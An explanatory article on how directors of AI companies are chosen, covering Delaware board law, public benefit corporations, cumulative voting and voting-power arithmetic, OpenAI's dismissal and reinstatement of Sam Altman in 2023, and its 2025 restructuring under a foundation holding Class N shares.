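# Who chooses the board of an AI company: selection and voting mechanisms

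## What a board does and who elects it

A board of directors is the group of people with legal authority over a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions. In a company that develops advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the directors can also delay or forbid the release of a new model. Shareholders choose the directors of most companies. Elsewhere, the choice belongs to the sitting directors (a self-appointing board), a trust, a foundation, a founder with extra votes, the employees or a government. The word "electorate" here means whoever has the right to choose directors.

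Much of the relevant law is Delaware's, because so many companies register in that American state, wherever their offices are. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, focuses on Delaware for that reason. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is a Delaware corporation. Many of the state's rules on boards are defaults that founders can change in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a company, or in the bylaws, which rank below it.

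### What directors can and cannot do

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law. Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires a company's affairs to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In a sizable company, the board appoints officers, above all the chief executive, who run the business under its direction. The officers hire the engineers, sign the contracts and decide what to train next. Directors meet periodically to hear reports and vote. If enough directors attend, a majority of those present decides, so a lone director who thinks a model is unsafe can argue against its release but cannot order anyone to stop it.

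Shareholders cannot appoint a company's officers themselves, even when they own most of the company. *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) reports a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, against a majority shareholder who had tried to do so. Shareholders can rewrite the bylaws, but they cannot use that power to install officers directly. A shareholder who wants a different chief executive therefore has to get a different board first, which is a large part of why people fight over board seats.

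*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's summary of its law, notes that some major transactions require the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval. Mergers and the sale of substantially all of a company's property are the usual examples. Launching a product is ordinary business, so the board decides whether to release an AI model, unless it has left that decision to the officers.

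The board can also delegate most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. A company could, for example, let a safety committee make the final decision on releases. Such a committee cannot amend the bylaws or approve anything the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Only directors can sit on it, so whoever elects the board also determines who is available for the committee.

Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully. In an ordinary company, they owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Courts defer to the business decisions of directors who meet these duties, so a shareholder who merely thinks a decision is foolish will usually do better to vote the directors out than to sue them.

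The weak point in a board's oversight is its information. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's own officers and employees. This is reasonable because directors cannot check everything themselves, but it means the board gets most of its information from the managers it supervises. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) adds that many directors work only part-time and need an independent ally inside the company.

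### Ethics boards

An ethics board might be such an ally, but its role differs from that of a board of directors. Schuett and colleagues use "ethics board" for any collective body meant to promote an organization's ethical behaviour. It might comment on research plans, commission outside audits or give whistleblowers somebody to talk to, but it usually cannot force the directors to do anything.

Two failures show that a body called a board can have little power. Google shut down its external advisory council on AI one week after announcing it, amid resistance to some of the people it had chosen. Axon, which makes police equipment, announced plans for taser-armed drones for schools without first consulting its ethics board. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board. Resigning was the strongest action they could take, and it did not change who the company's directors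 were.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went further with its Oversight Board, whose decisions on content bind the company. A company can therefore limit its own discretion on a defined subject. But the Oversight Board only covers content on Meta's platforms and has no vote on who runs Meta.

### Shareholders as the default electorate

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law. Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets default rules for electing directors, which a company's certificate of incorporation can change. Shareholders vote at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote for each seat. The candidates with the most votes win, even without a majority, so an unopposed nominee can take a seat with very few votes. If a company goes thirteen months without an annual meeting, any shareholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery to order one.

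Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove directors between elections, with or without cause. If the company has a staggered board, in which directors are divided into two or three groups and only one group is up for election each year, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. With three equal groups, even someone who holds 90 percent of the votes needs two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

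The certificate can also divide shares into classes, each with its own rights, and give one class the right to elect particular directors. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic uses this arrangement to let a trust elect directors to its board.

Few shareholders of a large company attend the meeting. Most vote by proxy, authorizing somebody else to cast their votes. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* (2024), a legal history, traces how American managers in the nineteenth century used this practice to sideline shareholders, collecting the proxies of small holders and using them to stay in office. Until late 2022, when new federal rules put all the candidates on a single form, a shareholder voting by proxy in a contested American election could not easily choose a mix of rival candidates. The people who decide a company's elections in practice may therefore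 be quite different from those formally entitled to vote.

One vote per share is itself a product of that history. In the early nineteenth century, many American corporations limited the votes of their largest shareholders. Historians have not agreed on why the limits disappeared. *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance* attributes this to large investors' need for more votes to resist managers who held other shareholders' proxies. If that is right, the rule that now seems natural began partly as a defence against capture, in which the people a board should check control who sits on it or what it decides.

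### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

Not all AI companies are ordinary corporations. Some are controlled by nonprofits, which have no shareholders. Under Delaware's default rule, the members of a corporation without stock elect its governing body, with one vote each, but the founding documents can set different rules. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors who dismissed him had no fiduciary duty to increase anyone's profits.

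The public benefit corporation lies between the two. It is a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law. Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside counsel who helped design the company's structure, report in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

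A director satisfies the duty to balance with any decision that is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that gave revenue much more weight than safety would probably meet that standard. Every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit, including its objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress and the facts about that progress. It has to publish the statement only if its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it.

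The statute expressly provides that the public benefit does not give directors a duty to the people who stand to gain from it or whom the company's conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, and only if they hold, alone or together, at least 2 percent of the shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is the smaller amount. Plaintiffs would therefore need about $2 billion of stock in an unlisted company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million the day after it listed. In this respect, a public benefit corporation is harder to hold to its duties than an ordinary Delaware corporation. As the law-teaching site Open Casebook points out, an ordinary corporation has no minimum shareholding for a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf.

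Founders choose to form a public benefit corporation mostly because it protects directors who want to put safety first. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that shareholders would find it harder to sue a board that had put safety ahead of profit. He also said he knew of no way for the public to sue over neglect of the mission, and he described the form as giving the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". How the board uses that flexibility depends on who the directors are. The statute keeps the ordinary election rules, so shareholders elect the board unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

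### How the voting rule changes the result

The method of counting votes can decide who controls the board, even when the voters are the same. Under ordinary voting, also called straight voting, each share carries one vote for each open seat, and a holder can't put more than one vote per share on any one candidate. If a company has 1,000 shares and seven open seats, a holder of 501 shares can give 501 votes to each of her seven candidates, while the other shareholders can give at most 499 to any of theirs. She therefore fills all seven seats, even though the others hold 49.9 percent of the shares.

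Cumulative voting gives each shareholder the same total number of votes as ordinary voting but lets her put them all on one candidate. If a company has 1,000 shares and seven board seats, a holder of 126 shares has 126 × 7 = 882 votes. The holders of the other 874 shares have 6,118 votes. However they divide those among seven candidates, at least one gets no more than 874, so her candidate wins a seat. With 125 shares, she could only be sure of a tie, at 875 votes each.

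The general rule follows from the same reasoning. Let S be the number of shares voted and D the number of seats, and suppose that a holder of x shares wants n seats. She has xD votes and gives each of her n candidates xD/n. To deny her the last of those seats, her opponents must get D − n + 1 candidates past hers, and they have (S − x)D votes to do it with. She is safe when

x/n > (S − x)/(D − n + 1), which simplifies to x > nS/(D + 1).

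In the example, a holder needs more than one eighth of the shares for each seat. The table shows how many seats a holder is sure to win if everyone else votes together against her.

| Shares held, of 1,000 | Seats under ordinary voting | Seats under cumulative voting |
|---|---|---|
| 126 | 0 | 1 |
| 251 | 0 | 2 |
| 376 | 0 | 3 |
| 501 | 7 | 4 |
| 626 | 7 | 5 |
| 751 | 7 | 6 |
| 876 | 7 | 7 |

Under cumulative voting, a shareholder with a majority of the shares can still win a majority of the seats, but she has to divide her votes carefully. If she has 501 shares and spreads her votes evenly over seven candidates, as she would under ordinary voting, each gets 501 votes. An opponent with 499 shares can then give four candidates about 873 votes each, winning four of the seven seats and control of the company.

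A staggered board weakens cumulative voting because fewer seats come up at a time, so each takes more shares to win. If only two of the seven seats are open, winning one takes 334 shares instead of 126. In 1955, the Supreme Court of Illinois struck down a law permitting staggered boards because they weakened cumulative voting in this way, according to *Cumulative Voting for Corporate Directors under the Illinois Constitution* (Kurnik, 1974). Illinois had written cumulative voting into its constitution in 1870, after newspapers exposed the "rings" that ran some railroads at the expense of minority shareholders.

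By 1900 a dozen states had done the same, according to *Voting Rights in Corporate Governance*, but Delaware, New York and New Jersey never made cumulative voting compulsory. A Delaware company has it only if its certificate provides for it. In 1970, delegates who wanted to keep the Illinois mandate predicted that companies would never grant the right if it were optional, since promoters, not minority shareholders, have the charter drawn up.

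### Votes and voting power

A member's share of the votes can also differ from its share of the power. The standard example comes from the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. From 1958 its Council of Ministers gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, because it would matter only if the other members cast exactly 11 votes in favour, and they all had even numbers of votes.

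The Banzhaf index, which the American jurist John F. Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s, measures this. Six members can vote yes or no in 64 combinations. A member's index is the number of combinations in which changing its vote alone would change the result, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. France could change the result in 20 of the 64 combinations, Belgium in 12 and Luxembourg in none. Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003) gives the resulting values as 0.238 for each of the three large members, 0.143 for each of the two medium-sized ones and zero for Luxembourg, although Luxembourg had 5.9 percent of the votes.

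According to *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018), Luxembourg was powerless only in weighted votes on proposals from the European Commission, the Community's executive. In other weighted votes, at least four of the six states also had to agree. France, West Germany and Italy together had 12 votes but were only three states, so this second rule gave Luxembourg some power because it could supply the fourth.

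The same arithmetic applies to shareholders. If three holders have 49, 49 and 2 percent of the votes and a majority decides, any two of them can win together, so all three have equal power. If one large holder transfers 2 percentage points to the other, the holder with 51 percent has all the power. A founder with 40 percent has nearly all the power when the rest is held by thousands of small holders who vote independently, because their votes will tend to split about evenly, with some 30 percent on each side, and the founder's votes then decide the outcome.

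The index assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely. Felsenthal and Machover defend the index as a measure of the influence a voting rule alone gives voters, rather than the influence they have in practice. A large investor who always sides with the founder has voting power by this measure but does not act as a check on the founder.

### Why the electorate might matter for AI safety

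Who elects the board matters to more people than investors, because investors do not bear all the consequences of its decisions. People who want a different electorate for AI companies' boards start from commercial pressure. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market for longer brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives more confidence that a launch is safe, and that the two are at least in theory in tension. Directors who depend on shareholders for their seats have a reason to favour an early launch. Schuett and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead companies to cut corners on safety, and that new investors can gradually shift a company's focus towards profit.

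Shareholders also lose money when their company causes an accident, and Anthropic's founders hold, according to Morley and colleagues, that safety and commercial success go together. This may be enough incentive to avoid small and moderate harms. The incentive becomes less adequate as the possible harm grows, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment, and the rest of the damage falls on people who hold no shares and have no vote. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point to TIME when he cited national security and the risks of autonomous models as examples of externalities, the costs that a market leaves with outsiders.

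Customers can judge whether a model is useful, but they also have little way of knowing how long the company tested it or which warnings it set aside. Schuett and colleagues observe that misconduct is hard to detect from outside, and that insiders may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear. Directors are among the few people who are entitled to ask about these matters and have the authority to act on the answers before a release.

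These are reasons to doubt that shareholders are the right electorate, but they do not show who would be a better one, and they provide no evidence that directors chosen by anyone else would take fewer risks.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, drew a different lesson. In a 2024 *Economist* article that TIME quotes, they argued that self-regulation by companies will prove unenforceable under the pressure of immense profits, and that governments must play an active part. The case for law over board design is strong. A law binds every competitor, so a careful company does not lose ground by obeying it, whereas even an excellent board restrains only one company. Officials can also enforce a law on behalf of people who hold no shares, which the public benefit corporation statute does not provide for.

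From the start, the case for board design rested partly on timing. Morley and colleagues reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders thought AI developers did not yet face the sort of laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies. On that view the board is a stopgap, but it would still matter under a strict law. A statute can require tests and set penalties, but someone inside the company still has to decide what to do when a test result is ambiguous and a rival has just launched a product. The need for law is therefore a strong reason not to rely on boards alone, but a much weaker reason to be indifferent about who sits on them.

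### Five questions for any arrangement

The power to appoint directors is only one part of a company's governance arrangements. Anthropic's lawyers, for instance, also had to settle who would appoint the members of its trust, what information those members could request, who could amend the documents and who could sue over a breach. Five questions show how companies differ.

1. **Who chooses the directors?** The answer includes whoever nominates the candidates, since an election with one name for each seat leaves the voters little to decide.
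2. **Who can remove them?** If nobody can, the board is safe from pressure, and also entrenched: its members keep their places whether they perform well or badly.
3. **What information do the choosers have?** An electorate that knows only what management tells it cannot judge whether its directors stood up to management.
4. **Who can change the rules?** A founder's promise lasts only as long as the people with the power to amend the certificate want it to.
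5. **Who can enforce them?** A rule that only the company's own directors or largest investors can take to court protects the public only when those people choose to sue.

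## OpenAI's self-appointing board and the crisis of 2023

OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. In November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back four days later. Much of the evidence about those days comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, accused them of abandoning its charitable mission. Several of the people involved testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

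### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors. Employees moved to one of these subsidiaries and also received equity. The nonprofit's board oversaw the whole group.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of AI law, describes the terms OpenAI's investors accepted. They agreed to cap their profits at up to one hundred times their investment. One subsidiary's partnership agreement put the charity's purposes ahead of profit. OpenAI also promised that investors would not benefit from licences for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

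Investors therefore had a claim on profits but no vote for the nonprofit's directors, who owed their fiduciary duties to the charity's purposes. David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean and a paid expert witness for Musk, told the jury that it is appropriate for such a board to dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The case for this design was that investors could not vote directors out, so directors would be freer to put safety first. Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, said in a deposition played at the trial that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a structure built to resist investor pressure. But she said the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

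The board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three of them, the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, left during the year, and the others did not replace them. The six remaining directors were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and McCauley. The four directors who dismissed Altman were a majority of these six, but on a board of nine they would have needed a fifth vote.

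### From the first complaints to the vote

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that, at the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document with evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He had also discussed the matter at length with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite.

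Toner had given her account in a 2024 podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. By her account, two executives told the directors in October 2023 that they could not trust him, and sent screenshots as evidence.

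That same month Toner published a co-written paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favorable to Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. Sutskever, who voted with her in November, testified in a 2025 deposition that he had thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported removing her.

The four directors told almost nobody except their lawyers what they planned. Toner said they kept it secret because Altman would do everything in his power to undermine the board as soon as he suspected anything. On 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had dismissed him. In a public statement, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned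 as president.

### Four days in November

Murati became interim chief executive, and the staff wanted to know what Altman had done. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported at the time that official explanations kept coming but did not settle the question. Meanwhile, Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

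The remaining directors looked for a way to resolve the crisis without Altman. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that they met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was not enthusiastic about the idea, and the merger did not happen.

Microsoft was by then OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left. He testified that he wanted to prevent OpenAI's collapse (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

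The staff then signed an open letter demanding Altman's return and the board's resignation. About 700 employees are usually reported to have signed and threatened to quit. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair after the crisis, later put the share at over 95 percent of employees. Murati signed first, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, who like Murati was among those whose complaints had led to the dismissal, also signed.

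According to Sutskever, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Her reply makes sense if the directors' duty is to humanity and the company is only a means to serve it, but Sutskever thought she was plainly wrong in the circumstances, and he voted to reinstate Altman.

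On 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. OpenAI announced a new board of three: Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board.

Accounts of who chose the new directors differ. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, suggested in court that Altman's conditions for returning had included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. Altman answered that the outgoing board had technically dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Toner says that staff heard they must choose between a board of Altman's choosing and the company's destruction, and that neither happened. Formally, the sitting directors still chose their successors, but they did so while most of the workforce was threatening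 to leave.

### The review and the disputed reasons

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

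WilmerHale concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. In December 2023 Toner also denied that the dismissal was an attempt to slow the company down, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. But one of her complaints was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, and *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a report on the trial, lists the release of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the vote.

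These accounts are compatible, because a director can have no objection to a particular model and still conclude that she cannot tell whether the next one is safe. Toner described the loss of trust in those terms, saying that the chief executive was the board's main source of information and the directors could no longer believe him. The summary's wording is accurate about the immediate cause but leaves out why trust mattered so much to this board.

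Altman told the jury that he had not tried to deceive the directors and regretted "the misunderstandings". Some of the evidence against him was also weaker than the length of Sutskever's document suggests. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and that he had not checked some of her claims with the people they concerned. He had written that Altman misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but did not know whether the review had taken place.

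KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned the company's shift to a for-profit business, so the trial did not settle who was right about Altman's firing.

### Why a valid vote did not hold

Nobody seriously disputes that the four directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. In a 2024 podcast, which Molo played in court, Altman said the board had this power but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called its own kind of governance failure.

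The employees had no vote, but they could leave, and OpenAI could not have replaced them quickly. Many also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a sale in which employees could sell shares to outside investors. After the dismissal, investors began to withdraw from such purchases and considered valuing the equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

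Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's servers. Altman had once told an interviewer that losing them would effectively paralyse the company's work. Nadella's offer also made the staff's threat believable, because several hundred people could expect to move together and carry on with much the same work instead of looking for jobs separately.

The directors had no comparable supporters. A board elected by shareholders can ask them for support against a chief executive, but OpenAI's directors had been chosen by other directors. They had also given the public and the staff just one sentence of explanation, about candour. Murati could have told her colleagues about her own part in the affair, but Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind" (quoted in Big Technology's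 *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

### The amoral drift argument

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats these events as a case of "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the tendency of listed companies to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company's shares and plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder dislikes pollution, but her shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome. If she would pay $100,000 to prevent the damage and has a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive, an extra ten cents is enough to make her sell. Enough shareholders reason this way for the bid to succeed, so directors who want to keep control adopt the polluting, more profitable strategy before anyone bids. Many directors also believe the law obliges them to maximize shareholder value, which pushes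 them the same way even when there is no bidder.

The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss all take power away from ordinary shareholders: binding provisions in the charter, shares with extra votes, or a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI already had a board of the last kind. According to the chapter, it had guarded against ordinary shareholders, but the danger came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold equity and also provide something the company cannot do without. The business can carry on if an unhappy ordinary shareholder sells, but it may not survive if the engineers leave or the supplier of computing power withdraws.

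The events of November fit this account in several ways. The nonprofit's protections against investors worked as designed, since no shareholder voted the directors out or sued them into reversing their decision. The pressure came from employees and Microsoft, who both held stakes in future profits. Later events also look something like drift. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the company had become more focused on products and had dissolved two teams concerned with the long-term risks of AI, and that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

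The evidence about motives is much weaker, and the chapter describes its account as partly speculation. Employees had reasons to sign other than equity. Toner mentions the coming share sale, but also love of their teams, fear for their jobs, and fear of Altman, whom some had seen retaliate against critics. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), Altman gave the podcaster Raj Shamani a more flattering explanation, crediting a group of people motivated by the same mission.

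The theory does not fit Sutskever or Altman well. Sutskever voted for the dismissal despite holding equity, which was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. He later said under oath that he was not worried about losing that equity when he changed sides. The theory presents Altman's return as a victory for profit, but he held no equity in OpenAI. If WilmerHale is right about the board's reasons, the board was also not choosing between a safe strategy and a lucrative one. The theory explains why the staff and Microsoft could force a reversal better than it explains why the staff wanted one. Employees on fixed salaries might have signed the same letter if they believed their company was about to collapse.

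The chapter suggests paying employees in shares whose number depends on safety results, although somebody would have to measure those results, and some dangers might appear only long after the shares had vested. It also considers paying staff in cash raised through bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its mission. Either remedy might weaken the financial motive, but the company's engineers would still be just as hard to replace.

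### Powerless, clumsy or rightly overruled

The board's design probably did not leave it powerless whenever the people who controlled the money, staff and computing power objected to a vote. The directors won some concessions in the settlement: Altman returned without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed, and an outside law firm reviewed the affair. They also never tried the obvious alternative of publishing their evidence and asking Murati to stand behind it.

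A second view is that these particular directors misused a workable power. WilmerHale's list of procedural faults supports this view, as does Sutskever's deposition, in which he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. The journalist Kara Swisher called it "a clod of a board". Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, rejects that judgment in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* and thinks Toner's account vindicated the directors. Toner's defence of the secrecy is also plausible, because warning Altman might have cost them the vote. But it does not explain why they said so little after the vote, when Altman already knew what the secrecy was meant to hide from him. Legal advice and promises to witnesses may have constrained them, but they chose to act before they could explain themselves.

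On a third view, the board was right to give way. Four directors, elected by nobody outside the board, were about to wreck an organization of several hundred people, nearly all of whom objected. Those employees knew Altman's work firsthand, and many had joined because of the mission that the directors invoked. Taylor relied on this argument when he answered Toner in 2024, citing the 95 percent of employees who had objected.

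The figure is impressive, but a letter is a poor substitute for an election. Colleagues and managers could see who had signed, so employees who refused risked having it held against them if Altman came back. The signatories had also heard much less from the directors than from Altman's supporters. Even an informed secret ballot of employees would have excluded the people who use OpenAI's models or bear their risks, whose interests the nonprofit existed to protect. The letter is good evidence that the board could not run the company without Altman that week, but weaker evidence about whether he should have led it.

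The second view seems closest to the record, though the first is partly right. Better preparation might have kept the decision from being reversed, but nothing in the structure would have guaranteed that, because the directors' authority over the staff and Microsoft depended on persuading them.

Toner told the *Decoder* podcast in November 2026 that she would of course vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures that involve more people with more perspectives. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she called on companies to disclose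 how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems.

### The five questions for a self-appointing board

Sitting directors decide whom to consider for the board and whom to appoint. People tend to trust candidates who resemble them, so a small group can keep choosing similar directors for decades without anyone outside having a say. That is useful if the founders chose well and want a mission to outlast them. But because so few people hold all the appointing power, anyone who can put enough pressure on them can replace nearly the whole board at once, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. In March 2024 the new directors elected three more, all with senior corporate experience, and restored Altman's seat, using the same selection method as when Toner and McCauley were on the board.

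Only a court or the other directors could remove a director. This protected directors from outsiders but left each one's seat dependent on the others, which helps to explain why a dispute over Toner's seat became part of the conflict over Altman's job.

OpenAI's directors chose the board's members themselves, so their choices depended on what they knew, which was often little. Toner testified that she was not surprised to learn of ChatGPT from screenshots, since she was used to the board not being well informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*. The new board created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which gives directors a source of information other than the chief executive. The hotline does not inform outsiders, who still have only a summary of the WilmerHale review.

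The directors could also change most of the rules, since they didn't need shareholders' consent. The new board rewrote its governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policy within months, and the recapitalisation of October 2025 replaced the capped-profit structure. The charitable purpose limited the directors only to the extent that somebody could enforce it.

For a nonprofit of this kind, usually only the directors themselves or the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the mission. Investors, employees and users generally cannot. Musk, a donor, did get to trial two and a half years after Altman's dismissal, but he lost. An attorney general has no financial interest in the company's success and is therefore better suited than a shareholder to protect a public purpose, but must learn of a breach before acting on it.

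## OpenAI's foundation-appointed board since 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would have run the company, while the nonprofit hired its own staff and supported charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit's board, which had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

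OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is registered. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out that a future nonprofit board could therefore, in theory, dismiss the company's leaders again.

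When the restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

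### Class N shares

The foundation's 26 percent stake would not normally be enough to choose the whole board. Its power to do so comes from a separate share class, Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the foundation holds those shares. Investors can therefore put billions of dollars into the company without getting a vote on its directors. Anthropic's trust similarly elects directors through a special share class, Class T.

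OpenAI first considered special voting rights for its nonprofit as a way to fend off hostile bids from Musk, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*. Such rights can protect the mission or the people already in charge. Which they protect depends largely on who sits on the foundation's board, and its directors still choose their own successors, as they did in 2023. The restructuring added a second board but gave no one new a role in choosing the members of either board.

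The nonprofit foundation controls less than it did before 2025, when it managed the whole business. Outside safety and security, it can now choose directors and veto a short list of changes to the company.

### Who else can remove a director

The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the foundation's board "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware News (2025) reports the same distinction in the commitments that Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained. However, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the foundation's alone, and OpenAI mentions only that the foundation can replace directors "at any time".

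According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), which cites the company's certificate of incorporation, a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove a director, but shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain is a coalition that opposed the restructuring. A former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups signed the statement.

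The other shareholders would find it hard to reach two thirds without the foundation. If every share carries one vote, they had 74 percent of the votes when the restructuring closed, so holders of about 90 percent of their shares would have had to vote together. Microsoft could have stopped them by refusing to join, since the rest had only 47 percent. The required proportion falls as the company issues new stock and dilutes the foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that a funding round in March 2026 may have reduced that stake to 22.3 percent, in which case about 86 percent of the other shares would be enough.

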